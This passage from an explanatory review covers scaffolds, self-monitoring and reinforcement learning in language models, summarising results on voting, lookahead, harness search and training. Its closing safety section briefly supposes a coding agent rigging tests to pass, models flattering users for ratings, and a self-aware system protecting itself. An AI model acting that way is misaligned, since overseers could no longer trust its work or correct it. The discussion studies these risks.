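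A call that sees only the current position also can't tell that an earlier call made a mistake. To address this, Pushkin and Abbé's system first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they differ, it asks the model to play out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote on what these sequences imply for the current move. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it.

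With 13 counters on each side, a solution takes 195 moves. Voting on single moves never solved this version with o4-mini, while looking ahead solved it in 76% of attempts. With GPT-5.2 and 15 counters on each side, looking ahead raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Splitting a task as finely as possible can therefore remove information that the model needs to catch its own mistakes. However, the system looks ahead only when the first answers disagree, so it accepts a mistake that the model makes every time, just as Cao and colleagues' controller accepts a confident wrong answer.

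## Why a scaffold can improve a strong model, and when its parts interfere

Models often do better when an outside program runs procedures such as voting on each move or looking a few moves ahead, even though these are simple enough that a capable model could presumably carry them out by itself. Early systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad used simple loops that kept a set of candidate solutions, extended them and discarded some after a check. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, ask why a model capable of sophisticated mathematics should need this help. Part of the answer is that a scaffold can catch errors and keep each prompt short, but they suggest that it may also compute something the model can't compute in a single pass, however well developers train it.

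### A search that a fixed network can't do

Their example is finding a way through a network of one-way connections, such as railway lines. The model only has to look up whether a direct line runs from one station to another. The scaffold is a short breadth-first search program. It marks the starting station as reached, uses the model to check which unreached stations have a direct line from there, marks those stations as reached, and repeats this from each newly reached station.

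Suppose there are six stations and the lines are A→B, A→C, C→B, B→D, E→D and E→F. Can a passenger get from A to F?

| Round | Searching from | Not yet reached | Look-ups | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | D, E, F | 6 | D |
| 3 | D | E, F | 2 | none |

The search ends without reaching F, so the answer is no. It took 13 look-ups, and searching a network of N stations never takes more than N², which is 36 here.

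Gai and colleagues prove that this scaffold always finds the right answer, but that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't answer every such question by itself, even if its size grows polynomially with the map. Roughly, this is because longer routes take more rounds of search, and the transformer can't add layers to match.

A reasoning trace doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, if the input has 1,000 symbols and the trace has 10, each a 0 or a 1, only 2^10 = 1,024 traces are possible, and a circuit could check them all at once with two extra layers. A trace of 1,000 symbols has 2^1,000 possibilities, which is too many to check this way.

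The proof assumes that transformers calculate with limited numerical precision, so that circuits of fixed depth can imitate them. It also assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, a widely believed but unproved conjecture. If the conjecture is true, such circuits can't solve every problem that a machine with very little memory could solve if it always guessed the right next step. Finding a route is among the hardest of those problems.

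The theorem concerns maps that grow without limit, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular model will fail on a map of 50 stations. The model in the proof only looks up lines, so a simple table could replace it. The theorem explains why a search program can add to what a network does in one pass. It doesn't cover the long traces that reasoning models write, in which a model could carry out the whole search, so it doesn't show how much the program adds to such a model.

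### Brackets, boxes and arithmetic

Gai and colleagues also trained very small transformers on tasks where they could control how unfamiliar the test was. In one, the model had to write sequences of 64 brackets of four types, closing every bracket in the right order. The four types made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training data, and the harder test reversed these frequencies. The model alone got 94.7% right on the familiar mix and 65.0% on the reversed one. With a scaffold that deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker found a mistake, it got 99.6% and 87.3%.

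The scaffold therefore helped much more on the unfamiliar test. But the checker was always right, so it gave the model information about the new sequences that the model lacked. The result shows the value of a reliable check, and a model that had to judge its own brackets would probably gain less.

The other task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. The harder test had more puzzles with long solutions. One scaffold ran A*, a standard search algorithm, but considered only the two moves that the model rated most likely at each point. It solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the harder ones. A* can solve such small puzzles without a model, so the success on puzzles with long solutions is mostly due to the algorithm. The model helped by shortening the record of the search by about 36%. Another scaffold relied more on the model,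 undoing moves that lowered the model's estimated chance of finishing. It solved 76.5% of the familiar puzzles and 60.5% of the harder ones.

In a third task, sums with 20 operations, a model trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse alone than with a scaffold that checked each step. Once its training covered 19 or all 20 steps, it did as well alone as with the scaffold. A long enough trace can therefore replace a scaffold, as the theory allows, although models of the same size trained on a scaffold's records usually did worse than the scaffold.

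### Which parts help and which get in the way

Most scaffolds have several parts, and designers often assume that adding another won't hurt. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested this with five parts, each a short block of text in the prompt: instructions to plan, a set of tools, a structured memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and instructions to reflect after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on two tests. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one article, and its scores measure how well the words of an answer match the correct one. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, scored by the share of correct answers.

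| Parts in the scaffold | HotpotQA, 8B model | HotpotQA, 70B model | GSM8K, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.369 | 0.22 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
| Tools, reflection, structured reasoning | 0.271 | 0.441 | 0.43 |
| Tools, reflection, structured reasoning, memory | 0.213 | 0.405 | 0.42 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.24 |

The best combination of parts depended on both the task and the model. On HotpotQA, the small model did best with tools alone, but the large model did better with both tools and reflection. On mathematics, the small model did best with three parts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the combinations Liu tried on HotpotQA all scored about the same.

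Planning lowered scores the most. Liu calculated each part's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score over every possible order of adding the parts. For the small model, planning had a value of −0.029 on HotpotQA and −0.057 on GSM8K, while tools had values of 0.177 and 0.194. Reflection added almost nothing on HotpotQA (0.004) but helped on mathematics (0.065).

The combinations behind these averages differed widely. On HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised it from 0.160 to 0.254. A designer who tests each part separately could therefore keep or discard the wrong ones.

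Some of the pattern is noise. Over ten runs, the small model averaged 0.233 on HotpotQA with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. This gap is smaller than the one in the table but fairly reliable. Adding only planning or only memory to the tools made no reliable difference. Liu's broadest claim, that some smaller combination matched or beat the full scaffold in every setting, is weak evidence of interference because the best of many noisy scores will usually beat any single score.

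The results may also not apply to planning in general, because the model had only four steps per question and so had little to plan. The block describing the tools also contained the command for submitting an answer, so part of the tools' large value may come from letting the model answer at all. Liu argues that longer prompts weren't the problem, because the model did far worse with meaningless padding than with real parts. But the padding seems to have replaced the tools too, so the comparison can't show whether the extra text distracted the model.

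### Scaffolds that a program finds

Designers can also leave the choice of parts to a program. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and detailed records of every earlier scaffold, works out why they failed, and writes new ones. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds. On a text classification task, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read the detailed records and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores.

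Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, start from a minimal scaffold and try to avoid fitting it too closely to single tasks. Their agent proposes a change after each task, but before applying any, it compares the proposals from many tasks and keeps what they have in common. The resulting scaffolds beat human-designed ones across 13 settings. Hao and colleagues tested them on held-out tasks from the same domains, which shows generalisation to new cases of a known type.

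Lee and colleagues tested for wider generalisation by applying a scaffold found on three classification datasets to nine others, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best scaffold designed by people. They also found a scaffold for Olympiad-level mathematics that looks up similar solved problems. It raised accuracy on 200 new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search for the scaffold. However, an ordinary keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points. For programming, they searched for scaffolds and tested them on the same 89 tasks, so the gains there can't show generalisation.

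Later studies found less transfer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used a revised version of the same programming tasks and split them into 45 for searching, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for testing. The three models averaged 63.2% on the test tasks with both the original scaffold and the new one. *Bad Genius* (2026) reports a worse result. The best of nine scaffolds on a set of 30 questions beat the starting scaffold by 3.3 points, or one question, but scored 9.8 points below it on new questions.

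Whether a scaffold helps on new tasks seems to depend on how similar they are to the tasks it was developed on. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a scaffold developed on three system-optimisation tasks also helped on other tasks of that kind and with a different model, but gave no clear gain on unrelated types of task.

### More reliable or able to solve more

A scaffold can raise a model's score by solving more problems or by solving the same problems more often. Suppose one scaffold always solves the same five tasks out of ten, and another has a 50% chance of solving each of eight tasks and never solves the other two. On a single attempt at each task, the first scores 50% and the second averages 40%. After ten attempts at each task, the first has still solved only five, while the second has almost certainly solved all eight.

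*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to scaffolds found with Lee and colleagues' method. On 100 legal cases, where the model had to predict the criminal charges, a new scaffold raised a small model's accuracy on a single attempt by 25 points. Over 64 attempts, however, the small model solved 56 cases with the new scaffold and 53 with the old one, so most of the gain was in reliability. A larger model with the old scaffold solved 60 cases over 64 attempts, although it trailed the small model by 16 points on a single attempt.

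A scaffold can help a model solve more problems when it changes the information the model receives. One HotpotQA question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search repeated the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The new scaffold based its second search on the results of the first, and found the article 125 times. The new scaffolds barely increased the number of the hardest HotpotQA questions that the small model ever solved, but on hard tasks involving simulated apps, they raised the share that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

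Kim and colleagues also moved the classification scaffold to three new datasets. On a single attempt, it did slightly better than the original on two of them, but over 64 attempts its solve rate was 6 to 11 points lower on all three. One reason was that its code chose a prompt by the number and length of the labels. For a dataset of bank customers' requests, it used a prompt suited to legal cases, which can involve several charges. That prompt allowed several answers, so the model sometimes gave two labels when the task allowed only one.

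### Whether stronger models will make scaffolds unnecessary

Some evidence suggests that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Instructions to think step by step add almost nothing to models that already do so, and Liu's combinations made no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. Gai and colleagues tried small scaffolds on QED-Nano, a model trained to write Olympiad proofs. Merging several proofs brought no clear gain with five to seven calls, and a gain appeared only with 40. Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic prompt and a way to run commands are enough for most of the programming tasks that current models can solve.

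But the same model's scores from 2026 still vary widely between scaffolds. Lee and colleagues list results for two Anthropic models on the 89 programming tasks, and these four entries include both models.

| Scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.5% | 58.0% |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% | 62.9% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 74.7% |
| Found by automatic search | 37.6% | 76.4% |

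The gap between the best and worst of these is 10 points for the weaker model and 18 for the stronger one, which are similar relative gains of 37% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from designers tuning scaffolds to these public tasks, but these results give no sign that the stronger model depended less on its scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points, and another in which the ranking of leading models reversed between scaffolds.

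The effects are even larger in long games. Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own scaffolds while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. With the same 2,000-action budget, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when its scaffold stayed fixed, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, compared with 21.1. The agents wrote tools, such as one for comparing successive frames. But each scaffold served a single game, so this is evidence that agents can adapt during a task, not that they can find a method that transfers.

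Much of the disagreement comes from treating all scaffolds alike. Telling a model to plan or check its work helps less once the model does so by itself, but even a very strong model can't use reasoning that its scaffold has deleted. For instance, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games only when its scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning. Memory, tools and outside checks therefore seem likely to remain useful for longer than advice on how to think. However, Li and colleagues' written guidance helped their strongest models most.

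### What a fair test needs

A higher score shows wider generalisation only if the test includes types of task that played no part in designing the scaffold. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a careful but narrower test, on new questions of the same type. A program developed a scaffold on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then froze the scaffold, tested it on the 2023, 2024 and 2026 problems, and counted the calls it made. To test for wider generalisation, they could have tried the frozen scaffold on legal questions or web research. Researchers also need separate tasks for choosing among candidate scaffolds, or they may pick one that scored well by luck.

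The comparison should give both sides the same amount of computation. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority answer from five attempts is right 68% of the time, so a scaffold that makes five calls and scores 68% does no better than voting. Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison on all 89 programming tasks, without letting the models see whether their solutions passed the tests. A single attempt averaged 68.2%, and the scaffold produced by five rounds of revision averaged 67.4%. Letting the model choose among five attempts made with the original scaffold averaged 72.3%.

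Without worked examples written for the test tasks, the scaffold in *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* scored below all its rivals. A test that includes such examples partly measures the skill of the person who wrote them, so a fair comparison would give them to every rival or leave them out.

The test should also cover several models, including one close to the current best, because the combination that worked best for Liu varied by model. Repeated attempts would show whether a scaffold lets a model solve new problems or only solve more reliably the ones it could already solve. Researchers should report results on hard tasks separately, since Kim and colleagues found that overall averages hid weak results on them.

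To credit metacognition for a scaffold's gains, researchers would also need to compare the scaffold with a version that keeps the tools and memory but omits the planning and monitoring. In Liu's experiments, the tools accounted for about 70% of the parts' combined effect on HotpotQA, so a scaffold that plans, monitors and searches could score well because of the searching alone.

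## Training models to plan and monitor without a scaffold

A scaffold helps a model only while the scaffold is running, and it may call the model dozens of times for one answer. A model that had learned to plan and check its own work would do so in any program that used it. Reasoning models already do some of this, although their developers mostly rewarded right answers and didn't teach planning and checking directly.

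### How rewarding answers can produce habits

For many tasks it is hard to show a model the right steps but easy to check where it ended up. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the examples of a mathematical answer that matches the known result and a code change that passes its tests. Training on such tasks has three steps:

1. The model attempts a problem several times. The attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random.
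2. A program checks the final answers and ignores the working.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely.

Training a model on its own successful attempts can make habits such as checking more common, even if no one rewards those habits directly. Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its attempts, and is right 60% of the time when it checks and 30% when it doesn't. Out of 100 attempts, 6 are right with a check and 27 are right without one, so 18% of the right answers include a check. If the developer trains the model to reproduce only those right answers, and repeats the process, it will check about 18% of the time in the next round, then 31%, 47% and 64%. But a model that never checks at the start won't learn to check this way, because none of its successful attempts will include a check.

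*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) notes that researchers often see models check, backtrack and set subgoals more after this kind of training on mathematics. It suggests that the mathematical text used in pretraining already contained examples of these habits. Most modern models that write out their steps already set subgoals, but checking and backtracking are more typical of models that write long reasoning traces.

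### The habits a model starts with

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's starting habits matter. Two small models received the same training on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but by the end Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen had checked its work and backtracked far more than Llama.

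The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a few Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Examples that included backtracking brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30% to 35%, so the gain didn't come simply from writing more. Examples with backtracking and checking but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones.

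This is good evidence that the starting habits caused the improvement, because the researchers changed them and kept the later training the same. But Countdown can be solved almost entirely by trying a combination, checking it and starting again. When the examples showed all four habits studied, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal-setting and working backwards from the target. The training reinforced the habits that helped in this game, which isn't the same as teaching metacognition in general.

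A further experiment by Gandhi and colleagues is more encouraging about transfer. They trained one copy of Llama on general mathematical text rich in the four habits, and another on the same amount of text with few of them. After the same Countdown training, the first copy matched Qwen and the second improved little. The habits had therefore carried over from ordinary mathematics to a number game, though the model still needed training on the game.

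Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out those a model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models can already backtrack and check their work before this training, and that the training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one study, starting the answer of a model without reinforcement learning with a short opening such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from training. Another found that stopping models from writing words like "Wait" shortened their answers without making them less accurate. Some of the checking in a trace may therefore do nothing, and counting such words is a poor way to measure monitoring.

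### Whether the gains reach tasks without checkable answers

Checking is most useful when an answer is easier to check than to find. *SkillFactory* (2025) reports that models trained lightly on search problems of this sort don't transfer checking and retrying to other kinds of task, and that heavier training improves those skills but makes the models worse at a broader range of tasks.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found much wider transfer when they measured scores instead of habits. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies trained on mathematics problems, with a program that checked the answers. Others trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model, a neural network trained on people's preferences that scores a whole reply. The table also includes a copy trained on mathematics problems with the reward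 model. The last two columns show how often another language model preferred the copy's replies to a reference model's.

| Training | School and competition maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
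| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised programming scores by 24 points, even though the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation a good deal, but much less than training on chat did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did no better in conversation.

Chat training improved the models' mathematics about as much as mathematics training did, even though it used no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise some correct reasoning. The similar gains also fit the view that training mostly brings out abilities the models already had. The study doesn't show whether the models planned or checked more in conversation. They may not have, since reasoning models in Li and colleagues' traces largely stopped checking on problems without a checkable answer.

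### Teaching a model to imitate its scaffold

Another way to do without a scaffold is to record a model working inside one, then train a copy of the model to write out the whole process by itself. Gai and colleagues tried this with the tiny networks they had used for brackets and box-pushing puzzles. Networks trained from scratch on the records did worse than the original network without a scaffold. Networks that started as copies of the original did about as well as the original without a scaffold, but far worse than the original with one. More records, longer training and harder practice puzzles made little difference.

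Larger networks learned to match the scaffold and eventually beat it. A network of the original size could also match the simple bracket-deleting scaffold, but only on the familiar mix of brackets. These results fit the researchers' theory that a scaffold may carry out a computation too big for the model inside it.

They then tested competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, which solved about 31% of the problems alone. In the largest scaffold, the model wrote 64 separate solutions, merged them in groups of four into 16 new ones, and repeated the merging until one was left. This took 85 calls and solved 43.6% of the problems. Copies of the model trained on records of such scaffolds solved at most about 36% with a single response, roughly two-fifths of the scaffold's gain. These copies recovered most of the benefit of small scaffolds, but their accuracy collapsed when they had to imitate three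 rounds of merging.

A model with 4 billion weights, trained on the records in the same way, did better than the smaller model did with its scaffold. But the larger model was probably already better at mathematics, so this doesn't show that it learned more from the scaffold. Getting two-fifths of the gain from one response may still be a good bargain for anyone paying per call.

### Planning that survives a change of scaffold

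A model trained in one scaffold can perform worse in others. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested open-weight models in four coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, was trained on records from the OpenHands scaffold. It solved 52.6% of the problems in OpenHands, 44.2% in Claude Code and 37.6% in mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold. It solved only 8.4% in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its commands.

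The researchers suspected that these models had learned the training scaffold's way of planning. They first measured how much a plan could help. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of the problems in Claude Code without a plan, 48.2% when it wrote its own plan first, and 57.8% with a plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the planner could spend up to 500 extra steps exploring the code, so its plan may have included where the bug was and how to fix it. The gain could come from that information as much as from a better division of the work.

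They then collected 576 successful runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, planned and then repaired software inside Claude Code. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on these runs and tested it in two scaffolds not used in training.

| Scaffold | Writes a plan first | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | No | 42.8% | 52.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Code (used in training) | Yes | 48.2% | 55.8% | +7.6 |
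| OpenCode | No | 46.0% | 47.6% | +1.6 |
| OpenCode | Yes | 47.4% | 49.4% | +2.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | No | 35.4% | 39.2% | +3.8 |
| mini-swe-agent | Yes | 37.2% | 42.4% | +5.2 |

Thangarajah and colleagues report larger gains of 3.4 and 7.0 points on the unfamiliar scaffolds because they compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. On a like-for-like comparison, the gain on OpenCode is eight or ten problems out of 500, which could be chance. The gain on mini-swe-agent is more convincing. The trained model also solved 57.2% in a newer version of Claude Code, but they didn't run the untrained model there.

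The researchers conclude that the model learned a planning skill that transfers between scaffolds. The evidence that planning in particular caused the gain is weak, because they didn't compare the model with one trained on the same number of successful runs without plans. A model trained only on the planning stage gained 11 points when it didn't write a plan. The researchers think it had absorbed good habits for dividing up work. It may equally have learned to navigate code with Claude Code's tools, which would explain why most of the gain didn't carry over to other scaffolds.

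### A small model that supervises a larger one

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, take the split between object level and meta level more literally and give each level its own model. They don't train either one, so Meta-R1 is a scaffold, but it is useful to compare with training because it aims at the same habits. The object level is a reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion weights. The meta level is a much smaller model, with 1.5 or 3 billion. The system works in three stages:

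1. The small model lists what is known, what the goal is and what constraints apply. It rates the problem easy, medium or hard, and the rating determines how the large model should reason and for how long.
2. As the large model works, a program counts words such as "assume" and "wait". When either type becomes too frequent, or after a long stretch without a check, the small model looks for mistakes or loss of direction. If it finds any, the program inserts its advice into the large model's trace.
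3. When the time allowance runs out, the program inserts a sentence that makes the large model stop and answer.

On three sets of mathematics problems, the version with the better supervisor raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 84.0% to 87.0% while using 31% fewer tokens. With the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 89.5% and tokens fell by 24%. The widely quoted gain of 27.3% is the relative improvement over a rival method on one competition, where the rival scored 55% and the supervised model scored 70%. The same model without supervision scored 64.4% on that competition.

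Removing the second stage lowered accuracy most, by 1.4 points on school problems and 0.7 on harder ones, so monitoring during the work seems to help a little. Most of the benefit is saved effort. Another method that needs no training came close to Meta-R1 with the larger model (89.2%). All the tests used mathematics with known answers, so they don't show whether a small supervisor would help on unfamiliar kinds of task.

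### Predicting success before acting

Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, trained an agent to estimate its own chances of success. Their language-model version plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the language model generates five ways to continue. A small separate network, trained on earlier successes and failures, predicts how likely each one is to succeed, and the agent takes the first action of the one with the highest estimate. In one recorded game, when the agent was already holding the bowl, continuations that picked it up again scored 0.63 and 0.64, and one that went to the sink scored 0.87.

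The agent practised on 140 tasks and then attempted 134 new ones, with and without five practice games on each new task.

| Agent | New tasks solved without practice | New tasks solved after practice |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

Practice raised the accuracy of MUSE's predictions about itself from 60% to 85%, but MUSE already had nearly all of its lead before practice, when those predictions were poor. Practice raised the success rates of both MUSE and Reflexion by six points, though Reflexion makes no such predictions. MUSE's language model had also learned from successful games, and Valiente and Pilly attribute part of its advantage to this. They didn't test MUSE without the predictor, so we don't know how much it contributed.

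A version of MUSE for a simulated robot arm gives better evidence of generalisation to new kinds of task. After training on ten tasks such as opening a door, it solved seven of ten different ones within 20 attempts each, while a standard agent built on the same learning method solved none. MUSE predates today's reasoning models, and it may also be confident in mistakes it makes consistently, a weakness that Yax and colleagues later found in models working far from their training topics.

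### Who should decide how an agent learns

In all these methods a person decides what the model practises, how it learns and what counts as progress. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that models trained this way can't keep improving for long. They describe three parts of managing one's own learning: knowing one's abilities and the available methods, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. They call these functions intrinsic when the agent carries them out and extrinsic when people build them into a fixed loop.

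Fixed loops may fail in two ways. A loop designed for one domain may not suit another, for example if it relies on known answers and the new task has none. An agent may also outgrow its loop. For example, its ability to produce solutions may improve faster than its ability to judge them, so its own feedback stops being useful.

Liu and van der Schaar support their hypothesis by comparing three systems. STaR, which repeatedly trains a model on its own successful reasoning, leaves almost every decision to people. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own next task and stores new skills as programs. It outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum. The characters in Generative Agents, a simulated town, reflect on their experiences and change their plans. Because the systems had very different purposes, comparing them can't establish that control over learning made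 the difference. Voyager's result is more direct evidence, but it comes from one game, and Voyager never changes how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar accept that the hypothesis needs systematic tests.

They raise several other difficulties themselves. An agent in full control could get stuck in a loop that teaches it nothing, or improve in directions that people don't want. It would also need reliable self-knowledge, which language models often lack. And if a person instructs an agent to reflect on its learning, it is unclear whether the reflection is the agent's own. They respond by asking who makes the decisions during learning. They favour shared control, in which people might set goals and limits and give the agent more control over the rest as it proves trustworthy.

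A fixed recipe can also generalise better than Liu and van der Schaar's argument suggests. Yin and colleagues used one recipe and 5,000 chat requests to improve performance in mathematics, programming and conversation together. This result doesn't settle whether such recipes can keep working as agents improve, which is the issue that matters most to Liu and van der Schaar.

### Whether better self-monitoring would make AI safer

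Some people who work on AI safety hope that better metacognition would reduce the harm that models do by mistake. Models often produce work that reads well but is wrong, and they tend to agree with whoever is asking. These tendencies are especially worrying if developers rely on models for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because the errors may be hard for people to spot. A model that questioned its own conclusions could catch more of these errors. It could also work out which arguments in a large literature answer one another.

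Better monitoring might also make a model's behaviour more consistent. A coding agent about to rig a test so that its program passes could notice that this violates its instructions, much as a person may reread an angry email and decide not to send it.

Supporters of this view concede that the same skills would make models more capable, and so speed up the arrival of the systems they worry about. A model with bad aims would also pursue them more consistently. They still think training these skills is probably worthwhile, because developers are already working on them and capable models that can't catch their own mistakes seem worse. Nobody has measured whether the gain in safety would outweigh the gain in capability.

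One objection is that models flatter people because flattery earns good ratings, and better monitoring wouldn't change the ratings. Better monitoring might greatly improve code, where tests expose mistakes, but do little for conversation. Another objection is that a system that understands itself well may try to protect itself. Supporters answer that managing one's thoughts is a different skill from self-awareness, though they expect any very capable system to end up understanding itself. A third objection is that models already do valuable mathematics with little apparent self-knowledge, so developers might be able to build useful systems while deliberately limiting these skills. It is unclear how much ability those systems would lose.

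For agents that direct their own learning, Liu and van der Schaar propose hard limits on unsafe behaviour, tools that let people trace why an agent chose to learn something, and no trial-and-error learning outside a sealed test environment until people can monitor it continuously and step in.

Reinforcement learning in the Countdown experiment favoured whichever habits led to reward, which gives some support to the objection about flattery. If a model's reward depends on pleasing people, it may learn to monitor whether its answer will please them instead of whether it is true.
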